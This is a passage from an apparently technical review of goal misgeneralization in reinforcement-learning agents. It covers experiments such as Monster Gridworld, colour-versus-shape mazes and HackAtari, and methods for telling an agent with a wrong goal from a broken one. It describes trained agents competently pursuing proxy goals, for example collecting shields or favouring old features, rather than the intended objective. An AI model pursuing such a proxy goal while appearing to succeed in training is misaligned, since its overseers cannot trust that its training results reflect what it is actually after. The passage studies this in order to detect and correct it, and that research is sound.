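Shah and colleagues found a similar failure without rearranging any objects. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earns 1 point, and colliding with a monster costs 1 point unless the agent has a shield. If it does, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields earn no points, so they are useful only while there are monsters.

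Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes and tested them on 200-step ones. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is sensible. After that, trained agents have often destroyed every monster, but the agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields and picked up fewer apples as a result.

The experiment includes the comparisons that Keys and Chests lacks. Agents trained on the full 200 steps played the same test, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random, so they had stopped seeking shields. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically. Agents trained on 25 steps still collected some apples, which puts their behavior between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields.

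The agents' training contained evidence against the proxy, since apples earned points and shields never did. This evidence had little effect because an agent that always preferred shields would also have scored well in 25 steps. The same applies to Keys and Chests, where picking up a key never earned anything. Even when the reward is correct, an agent can learn to pursue a useful intermediate step as a goal if training includes too few situations where the step is useless.

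### A policy that a person can read

In all these experiments, the researchers had to infer the proxy from behaviour because a neural network is hard to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes a case where the proxy could be read directly, and Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), presents the same case. The agent's policy is a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Each question is about whether a particular object, such as a wall or lava, is on a particular square near the agent. The method trains the tree itself, so these are exactly the questions that determine the agent's actions. Some other methods train a neural network first and then approximate it with a tree, which may behave differently from the network.

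The agent learned DistShift, a small grid game where the goal square was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. It solved the game consistently, but its decision tree had only two main rules: keep an empty square on the left, which made the agent follow the wall, and don't step into lava. The tree had no rule for recognizing the goal, and the agent reached it because following the wall happened to lead there.

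Marton then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. Neural-network agents failed in the same way, but their shortcut was not visible beforehand. After the agent was trained with randomized positions, its new tree included rules for identifying the goal and walking into it, and it solved the randomized levels.

The case fits the definition of goal misgeneralization poorly, although both publications present it that way. An agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing another goal, so this looks more like a capability failure. The agent also trained on a single fixed layout, without the diversity that Langosco and colleagues consider necessary for goal misgeneralization. The case is better evidence that a positional shortcut can be visible in a policy before anyone moves an object.

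Readable decision trees cannot yet replace testing in general. On LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the tree averaged a score of −57, while an ordinary neural network averaged 241. The grid game also suits a tree because each decision can be based on a whole object. CoinRun agents receive raw pixels, and a tree with decisions based on one pixel at a time would be much harder to interpret.

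## What do agents follow when colour and shape are separated?

If the rewarded object has the same colour and shape in every training level, an agent can succeed by recognizing either. Langosco and colleagues separated the two features in a maze and concluded that their agent followed colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced most of this apparent preference to how computers store images. Brown and Young used different objects and a different network, and found that shape usually mattered more.

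### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. They placed every object at random in both training and testing, so the agent could not rely on position. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem in 89% of the 102 trials they counted. The sampling error is about six percentage points, so this agent clearly favoured the gem.

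The result is weaker evidence about shape than it seems, because the agent saw the mazes at low resolution. The largest mazes are 25 squares wide and the agent's view is 64 pixels wide, so each square is only two or three pixels wide. This is why the line often vanished. Objects that stayed visible were only one to four coloured pixels, hardly enough to show a shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that an agent trained on such pictures may have learned a fallback for when it can't see the line, such as following the left-hand wall.

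The objects also differed in unintended ways. The red line had a few yellow pixels, and the gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line. Burgert and colleagues describe a similar flaw in a standard set of test images for classifiers, where pictures meant to supply only texture also carried over colour and parts of outlines.

In the simplified mazes that Ramanauskas and Şimşek built to remove these faults, the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the vanishing line can't be the whole explanation. To find the rest, they tested at least 1,000 agents in over 10 million episodes.

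### When "colour" means one channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek began with 100 agents that had learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference but still moved about competently. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this change, because neither line is yellow.

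This happens because the network receives the picture as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, called channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue light at each point. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue. On a black background, a yellow line is therefore equally bright in the red and green channels, and an agent can find it through either one.

If an agent has learned to find the line through the green channel, a red line looks black to it and disappears into the background, so the agent sees only the gem and goes there. A green line looks exactly like the line from training, while the gem is equally bright but has the wrong shape, so the agent goes to the line if it has learned anything about shape. An agent that uses the red channel should go to the line when it is red and to the gem when the line is green.

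| Channel the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Gem (looks like a preference for colour) | Line (looks like a preference for shape) |
| Red | Line (looks like a preference for shape) | Gem (looks like a preference for colour) |

The same agent can thus seem to prefer colour in one test and shape in the other. An agent that chooses the gem may also still have learned something about shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* makes this point about image classifiers, which may represent an object's shape internally even when texture determines their answer.

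If the choice of channel were random, the red and green lines should have given similar results, but they differed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the maze backgrounds caused the difference, because their textures are not evenly spread across the three channels and could make the line easier to find in one of them. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the two lines gave much more similar results. Grey backgrounds also removed the difference, although those agents lost more of their competence in the tests. The background had affected which preference the agents seemed to have, even though it was not one of the features under test.

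They also tested the channel explanation directly by offering the agents from the black mazes a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If the explanation is right, agents that choose the green line over the red one should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. On the whole they did, but one preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem. An agent using only the green channel would not see the red line, so this one had probably learned the shape as well.

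Another result does not fit the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. Because the agents had no choice of channel, the researchers expected no misgeneralization. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued each, and the researchers could not say why. Tests of the same agents with a red line and either a blue or a green one may help explain it. Some agents reached the red line first more than 80% of the time, which is more than the 20% rate of accidental contact should allow. The researchers suggest that these agents may have taken the other lines for walls and avoided them. Yellow contains green, so the same avoidance might have kept some agents away from the yellow line.

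### Different seeds and rare agents

The agents in a batch differed only in their seed, yet some chose the line and others the gem. The training score did not reveal this difference, because all of the agents had learned the task.

Image classifiers had shown a milder form of this variation. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett et al., 2017) compared 15 networks that differed only in their seed and had almost identical accuracy. Each network had to match an object with one of two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour. The networks matched by shape 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. Within a single network, the preference shifted by as much as three standard deviations during training. A result from one saved version of a network may therefore not hold for a later version.

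Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rarer behaviour by training 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour channels, so there are more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and looked for outliers. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Another did worse than random movement whenever both lines were visible in only one channel.

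The estimate that such outliers occur about once in 500 agents comes from a single case in 512, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. The search also covered many kinds of behaviour, so it was likely to find something unique. Still, 1,000 levels per pair are enough to show that the strong preference for the gem was real.

Testers are likely to miss outliers this rare because few people train hundreds of copies of an agent. If 1 agent in 500 has a certain preference, a tester who trains ten has a 2% chance of getting one. For a 95% chance, the tester would need to train about 1,500.

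### A score for every object

In May 2026, Brown and Young trained agents on many objects instead of using many seeds. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), and they trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object. Their main analysis covered all 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

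The tests added one new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

To summarize the results, they gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted probability that the agent picks A over B is

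$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

If A leads by 200 points, the agent should pick it about 76% of the time. Reaching neither object scores zero, so a negative score means the agent is more likely to leave the object alone than to go to it.

Such scores can't describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But these agents were mostly consistent. When scores were fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs and tested on the rest, leaving out near-ties, their accuracy averaged 89.73% (the "about 90%" mentioned earlier). That average covers a larger set of 298 agents, including 190 whose training mazes could also contain a second, unrewarded object.

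Brown and Young then averaged the scores of all the objects that shared a feature. Among the agents with one stage of training, shape generally had more influence than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. But whether red outweighed shape depended on the shape it was paired with in training. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

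### Old values persist and block new ones

Agents trained in two stages still valued features of their first object. For example, an agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross valued crosses, but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds too. To check that this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first object. Agents that had encountered the feature in the first stage valued it much more at the end than agents that had never encountered it.

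The outcome was different when the two objects shared a feature. An agent that learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross ended up valuing red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food, for example, learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

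The learning curves suggest why this happens. An agent's reward often dropped when the goal object changed and then quickly recovered. For some pairs of objects it did not drop, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new object. An agent that heads for anything red will reach red crosses from the start, so learning about crosses would add little to its reward.

Blocking also makes the order of training matter. When two objects shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the objects had nothing in common. So when a trainer tries to repair an agent by retraining it, a new feature may have little effect if the agent can still earn the reward by following an old one.

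### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also built a method, *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with a simulated agent that has ten. The method works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. The object's own colour and shape get a 1 and the rest get a 0.
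2. Give the simulated agent a list **w** of ten adjustable numbers, and calculate the value of an object as $v=\phi\cdot S\mathbf{w}$. The matrix *S* determines how readily the agent learns each feature and how far learning one feature affects the value of others.
3. Turn the values into choices. With objects A and B in the maze, the probability of reaching A is $e^{v_A}/(e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}+1)$, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
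4. Simulate training by changing **w** in small steps so as to increase $J=p+\tau h(p)$. Here *p* is the probability of reaching the goal object, and $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ rewards uncertainty. The constant τ sets how far the agent stays from certain success.
5. If there is a second stage, start it from the **w** that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust *S*, τ and the starting value of **w** to reduce the error. This makes 57 numbers in total, which are the same for all 298 agents.

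With only the goal object in the maze, the effect of its value on *J* is

$$\frac{dJ}{dv}=(1-\tau v)\,p\,(1-p),$$

so learning stops when *v* reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a final value of about 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal. Each stage of training raises the values of the goal's features just far enough to reach this target.

A simplified case shows how this produces both persistence and blocking. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other, every value starts at zero, and the target is 1.4. In each stage, the goal's colour and shape then each gain half of what is still missing from the target.

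| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

In the second row, blue and diamond keep their values because nothing in the second stage lowers them. In the third row, red is already worth 0.70 when the second stage begins, so only another 0.70 is missing, and cross gets half of that.

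The real features are not equally easy to learn. With the fitted *S* and a start from zero, the model assigns about two thirds of the value to the cross shape after training on a red cross, but slightly more than half to red after training on a red diamond. This reproduces the reversal that Brown and Young saw in the real agents.

Brown and Young measured the fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an error that is zero for a perfect prediction. Guessing that all outcomes were equally likely gave an error of 0.368, and the method's error was 0.151. The lowest error possible with scores like these was 0.092, which requires fitting 7,152 separate scores to the agents' own choices. The method therefore achieved almost four fifths of the possible improvement over guessing. Its error was only slightly higher, at 0.153, on training histories it had not been fitted to. When it was fitted only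 to agents with one stage of training, its error for agents with two stages was 0.185, about half that of guessing.

A version that used only the last stage of training did worse, with an error of 0.204, so the earlier stage matters. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full method. Brown and Young take this to mean that order explains only a small part of the variation and that their model may not fully capture it.

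The method has been fitted to only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. It also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it could not represent an agent that pursues only objects that are both red and cross-shaped. Brown and Young used only one seed per training history. They argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this, which is reasonable for the averages but less reassuring for individual cases such as the red-diamond agent, given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results.

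### Why the studies disagree

Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to their use of a convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters. They cite Ritter and colleagues, whose image classifiers also relied more on shape. But the other maze agents used convolutional networks too, and the evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Scimeca and colleagues trained several types of network on simple pictures in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well, and the networks relied far more on colour.

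Training data may explain much of the difference between those two results. Ritter and colleagues tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and attribute the preference partly to how shape and colour relate to the labels there. Scimeca and colleagues deliberately made the cues equally useful. The mazes are more like Scimeca and colleagues' pictures, since the colour and shape of the goal object predicted the reward equally well, yet Brown and Young got the opposite result.

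The mazes differ in how easily an agent could pick up each feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that a classifier's reliance on a feature depends on this availability as well as on how well the feature predicts the label. In photographs of birds against backgrounds that suggested a different label, networks recognized the bird more often when the background took up less of the picture or had its colour removed. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) likewise found that every model it tested relied more on shape as the background texture became less conspicuous.

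In the mazes that Langosco and colleagues used, an object could be a few pixels across, so colour was almost the only feature available. Brown and Young drew each square 16 pixels wide, large enough to show a recognizable cross or ring. One of their three training colours was also the colour of the walls, which lowered the average for colour. Their red, green and blue objects had no colour channel in common, whereas the yellow gem shared one with the red line and one with the green line. The two studies also used different networks, learning algorithm settings and shapes. No experiment has varied all these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

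The same problem could affect the mouse that learned to reach yellow wedges of cheese. Suppose it finds them through the green channel, in mazes with a dark background. White and yellow are equally bright in that channel, so if the tester offers a yellow key and a white wedge, the mouse may choose the wedge. If the wedge is red instead, the mouse will see only the key. The tester could then report a preference for shape after the first test and for colour after the second. A claim that the mouse follows colour or shape in general therefore needs tests with several colours, shapes and backgrounds.

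## How can a tester tell an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely broken?

Suppose a tester moves the cheese into the dead end, and the mouse's return drops from 0.59 to 0. The return would be 0 whether the mouse walked to the corner as skilfully as before or spent the whole episode pushing against a wall. In other tests, the return falls because the altered level contains less reward, as may have happened in Keys and Chests.

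The tester needs to know whether the agent is broken or has the wrong goal because the two faults need different repairs and carry different risks. A mouse that can't cope with unfamiliar walls needs more mazes to train on, but more mazes wouldn't help a mouse that prefers the corner. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations.

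### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues separate the two cases formally with a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physical workings and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. It compares a description of the behaviour as that of a *device*, a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs, with a description of it as that of an *agent*, defined by the reward it tries to maximize. The better description is the one that makes the observed behaviour more probable.

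A falling stone is better described as a device than as an agent, because a desire to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "heat when it is too cold", and the agent description, "keep the room near the set temperature", are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues also discuss a network from AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, that plays well without searching ahead. It is simpler to describe this network as an agent trying to win than as a device specified by a huge list of numbers, so the test does not show whether a system plans internally.

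Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of situations and actions in one episode. The tester assigns prior probabilities η to a list of possible reward functions *R* and to a list of possible devices *d*, then averages over each list:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

If both descriptions start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

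$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\rm agt}(\tau)}{p_{\rm agt}(\tau)+p_{\rm dev}(\tau)}.$$

Langosco and colleagues define a policy as showing goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)>p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories.

The formula for agents has to allow for mistakes. Orseau and colleagues assume that at each step the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε. If there are four possible moves, only one of them is best at each step, and the agent takes the best one in *k* of *n* steps, then

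$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)=\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^k\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\right)^{n-k}d\varepsilon.$$

The mouse walks six steps to the corner while the cheese lies in the dead end. If it wants the corner, all six steps are best and the integral is 1/7. If it wants the cheese, all six are wrong and the integral is 1/7 divided by 3⁶, so the walk is 729 times more probable if the mouse wants the corner. If each of the 25 squares is equally likely beforehand to be the goal, $p_{\rm agt}$ is at least 1/175, or 0.0057.

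Suppose the device's rule depends only on the mouse's last move and whether there is a wall ahead. The first time a situation comes up, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. When the situation recurs, the formula that Orseau and colleagues use gives the earlier response a probability of 2/5. If the route is one step down, two right and three up, the mouse could meet five new situations and one familiar one. In that case, $p_{\rm dev}$ is (1/4)⁵ × 2/5, or 0.0004. After this one six-step walk, the probability that the mouse is an agent is at least 0.93.

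### The gridworld results

Langosco and colleagues tried the test on a 20-by-20 grid. They scripted four types of trajectory to imitate different outcomes of training, rather than training any agents. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Trajectory | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
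| Goal moved, agent goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, agent wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, agent reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test distinguishes the misdirected agent in the second row from the broken one in the third. The gap of 15.9 in the second row is in natural logarithms, so the trajectory is about eight million times more probable under the agent description. The test does not distinguish the misdirected agent from the successful one in the last row, because both pursue something competently. Only the reward distinguishes those two, so the definition needs both conditions.

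The result for the broken agent is much closer. The rounded scores of 72 and 69 would give a probability of 0.047, so the published 0.0674 presumably comes from unrounded ones. The script had this agent move at random for 50 steps unless it came across the path it had memorized. Fifty moves drawn evenly from four directions have a negative log-likelihood of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, which is almost exactly the device description's score. The device description therefore did no better than chance, and it scored better than the agent description only because the latter did slightly worse. The test did not find any rule that the broken agent was following.

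Real failures can be more systematic than this. For example, the decision-tree agent that kept to the wall in DistShift got stuck because it followed a rule. Orseau and colleagues' own example of a device is something that moves along walls, so the test would probably classify this agent correctly, as a device. "Keep moving right" in CoinRun is harder to classify because, like the thermostat's behaviour, it can be described as either a simple goal or a simple reflex, although the agent's skill at dodging enemies is evidence for a goal.

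### What the formal test needs

The verdict depends on the list of possible goals, which the tester has to supply. If the corner is missing from the list, a mouse that heads there will look like a device or a clumsy agent. In the gridworld, every goal was to reach a single square, so an agent that gathers several keys in turn would not fit any of them. Orseau and colleagues allow for such cases by letting the agent switch goals with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, but Langosco and colleagues left out this switching.

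The list of devices matters just as much, because a list of every possible program includes programs that plan. Any agent can then pass as a device if its description is lengthened by a fixed amount to include the planner. The gridworld avoids this by restricting devices to simple rules about the square ahead.

Computing the agent's side also means finding the best action for every goal on the list, which is easy on a small grid. For a game like CoinRun, the tester would ideally train a new agent on each candidate reward and see how it behaves, but Langosco and colleagues call this intractable. They also acknowledge that useful priors over goals are generally hard to define, and that systems of several agents don't fit the framework naturally.

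The other half of the definition also has a gap because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out, "low reward" has no formal definition. The paper reviews several reference points that researchers have used, including the best and worst possible returns and the returns from doing nothing and from acting at random. The choice of reference point can change whether a return counts as low. A mouse that visits the corner and then fetches the cheese from the dead end gets 0.21, which is poor compared with the best possible 0.73 but better than the 0 it would get by staying put. A tester should therefore state the reference point along with the threshold. Regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, is the natural choice for a test of goals, but it cannot show whether deploying the agent would be worse than not having one.

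### Practical signs

In practice, testers rely on rougher signs. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin but reached the end. They measured capability failures mostly with the coin in its usual place and goal misgeneralization with the coin moved, so the capability failure rate does not measure how often agents broke down in the altered levels. It is better to record every outcome in the same set of altered levels.

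Episode length helps distinguish the two because a competent agent usually reaches its goal quickly, whatever that goal is. This is why Ramanauskas and Şimşek scored capability by counting steps. A short episode can also mean that the agent died early, so the tester needs to know how the episode ended. In games with hazards, the tester can compare the death rate before and after the environment is changed. If the agent misses the coin but its death rate stays the same, it has probably kept its skills.

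Consistency across levels is another sign of a wrong goal, and it allowed Brown and Young to score objects by an agent's choices. But an agent that gets stuck in the same corner every time is consistent too. Varying the starting square helps show whether the agent is pursuing the corner. If it is, it will reach the corner from many starting points by different routes, while an agent that has memorized a sequence of moves will fail when it starts somewhere else. The gridworld scripts imitate this contrast, and a tester can check for it without computing any probabilities.

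### Easier levels as a control

These signs are less useful when an altered level might be harder. Blüml and colleagues dealt with this by testing agents on simplified Atari games. They expanded HackAtari to 224 variations of 33 games. The tool changes a game by overwriting values in its memory while the game runs. For example, it can stop the traffic in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, or remove the enemies in Seaquest.

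People recruited online tested whether the changes made the games easier. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played a variation for 15. The analysis included 128 of the 160 people who finished, although another passage in the paper gives 134. The table shows scores before and after the change in 5 of the 15 games, for people and for agents trained with two algorithms, IMPALA and PPO.

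| Game and change | People | IMPALA | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, player and ball turned red | 8 → 10 | 303 → 76 | 391 → 4 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 33 → 35 | 31 → 8 |
| Kangaroo, enemies and falling coconuts removed | 460 → 2,431 | 6,244 → 0 | 13,525 → 0 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | −15 → −12 | 9 → 6 | 18 → −15 |
| Bowling, pins altered | 110 → 192 | 45 → 62 | 67 → 80 |

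Blüml and colleagues report that IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Its raw score fell by that much in only nine. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where its raw score rose. They subtract a randomly acting player's score before comparing versions, and IMPALA scored below that player in both versions of Bowling, by a wider margin after the change. People did worse after the changes in two of the other nine games, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, so the changes may not have made those games simpler. In the remaining seven, IMPALA's score fell by more than half while people's scores rose.

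The human scores show that the variation isn't harder for a beginner, but not that an expert's skill would carry over. After half an hour of practice, people were still losing badly at Pong, so their scores had little room to fall when the game changed.

Another control is to train a new agent on the variation. *HackAtari* did this with PPO for nine variations. In a version of Boxing where the player can use only one arm, agents trained on the original game scored 1.9, while agents trained on the variation scored 82.2. The variation was therefore learnable, and the agents trained on the original game failed because of what they had learned. In Kangaroo without enemies, both groups scored 0, so that score does not show that the agents trained on the original game had learned a wrong goal.

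In Kangaroo, a tester can also easily mistake a faulty reward for a faulty goal. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to reach her child, but the game also gives points for punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues describe agents that would rather fight the monkeys as misaligned. These agents are pursuing the reward they were trained on, and removing the monkeys removes a source of that reward. If the designer wanted the agent to rescue the child, the reward was misspecified, which is a different problem from goal misgeneralization.

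If an agent scores lower after a change that makes the level easier, its success depended on something the change removed. This could be a proxy goal, but it could equally be a colour the network needs to find the ball.

### A wrong goal or a wrong cue?

In Pong, PPO agents went from winning most points to losing most of them once the opponent stopped moving after its shot. They rely on the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball, so they miss the ball when that paddle stands still. *HackAtari* presents both these agents and the CoinRun agents as examples of misalignment.

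A Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle might have either problem. Its goal might be to stay level with that paddle, which would be the wrong goal. Or its goal might be to return the ball, but it misjudges where the ball is because it uses the opponent's paddle as a cue. With a motionless opponent, either agent would move to the opponent's height and miss, so this test couldn't distinguish them by score or paddle movement.

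A useful test is to hide the opponent and leave the ball visible. If the agent still returns the ball, it can do so without seeing the other paddle, so following that paddle when it is visible looks more like a preference. *HackAtari* reports that agents could not catch the ball with the opponent hidden. This counts against calling the case goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it, since they require that the system can achieve the intended goal in the new situation. In CoinRun, by contrast, agents that could run, jump and dodge went past coins they could easily have reached.

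Hiding the opponent's paddle does not rule out that the agent's only goal was to match it, because an agent with that goal would then have nothing to follow. The tester could instead remove the ball and keep the opponent's paddle moving. If the agent stops following the paddle, it was using the paddle only as a guide to the ball. If it keeps following, the tester still can't tell whether the goal is wrong, because an agent that locates the ball only from the paddle would not detect that the ball was gone.

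The two are easier to tell apart in the cheese maze than in Pong, because the maze episode continues after the agent's mistake, while a point in Pong ends as soon as the agent misses. A mouse that uses the corner as a cue for cheese should leave when it finds none there, if it can recognize cheese, while a mouse whose goal is the corner should stay.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from errors

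The open question in Pong is an instance of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether an observer can work out what people want from what they do, given that people make systematic mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of their errors. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if

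$$p(R)=\pi.$$

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. One example is a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. This holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation would not help.

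The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they find that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Three of them fit the mouse that walks to the corner:

| What the mouse wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | It follows this policy regardless of reward |
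| To make exactly the moves that it makes | It always takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid making exactly those moves | It always takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |

Each of these pairs is only a few lines of program longer than the policy itself. A sensible pair can't be much shorter, because it too has to contain enough information to produce the policy. A tester also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible pair from one with both the goal and the planning reversed. A mouse that wants to reach the corner and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid the corner and plans as badly as possible, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

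Parts of this argument are informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and in some contrived languages the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture, with supporting evidence from psychology, that the sensible description of a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones. The sensible description of a trained agent in a small maze might be simpler than that of a person, but the mirror image would still exist.

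Armstrong and Mindermann's proposed solution starts from the fact that people constantly judge one another's aims and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient.

The agent-against-device test treats an agent's errors as random slips, spread evenly over the wrong moves. This is why it favoured the corner over the cheese as the agent's goal by a factor of 729, although a planner seeking cheese with a fixed false belief about where it lies would fit the same walk perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated errors of the same kind mislead methods that treat errors as random. In Pong, the errors all lead towards the opponent's paddle. If "keep level with the other paddle" were on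 the list of goals, the test would probably report it as the agent's goal, even if the agent was only misjudging the ball.

A tester also has access to the agent's training reward, training levels and network. In Pong, matching paddles never earned a point on its own, which makes it more plausible that the agent was following a wrong cue. This isn't conclusive, because reaching the corner never earned the mouse a reward on its own either.

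A tester who wants to repair an agent may not need to know whether it has the wrong goal or follows the wrong cue. For the Pong agent, the remedy in either case is to train it in games where the position of the opponent's paddle does not indicate the ball's height. Against the motionless opponent in *HackAtari*, PPO agents that had trained against it scored 18.1, while those trained on the original game scored −12.6.

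## Could a tester who chose every environment work out the agent's goal?

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal when an observer doesn't know how well the agent plans. An observer who assumes the agent always acts optimally can learn much more. *Inverse reinforcement learning* relies on assumptions of this kind. It starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, often to find out what a person wants.

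Most early inverse reinforcement learning methods used behaviour from one fixed environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the experimenter choose a series of environments and watch the same agent in each. One of its examples, a psychologist who studies a mouse's motives by rearranging its maze, is very close to a perturbation test. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment can work out an optimal agent's reward function to any precision, apart from differences that never affect behaviour.

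### Differences that never affect behaviour

Suppose one reward function makes four squares worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another makes them worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second is the first with 1 subtracted and the result divided by 3. An optimal agent behaves the same way under both in every environment, because subtracting 1 lowers every reward by the same amount and dividing by 3 shrinks every reward by the same factor. Amin and Singh call this *representational unidentifiability* and consider it harmless. They also prove that, when rewards depend on the state alone, shifting and rescaling are the only changes that leave optimal behavior the same in every environment. They therefore put every reward function on the same scale, with the worst state at 0 and the best at 1.

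No series of experiments can rule out that an agent's reward function is constant, because every policy is optimal when every state has the same reward. Amin and Singh require their method to succeed only for agents whose reward is not constant.

### A second rewarding square

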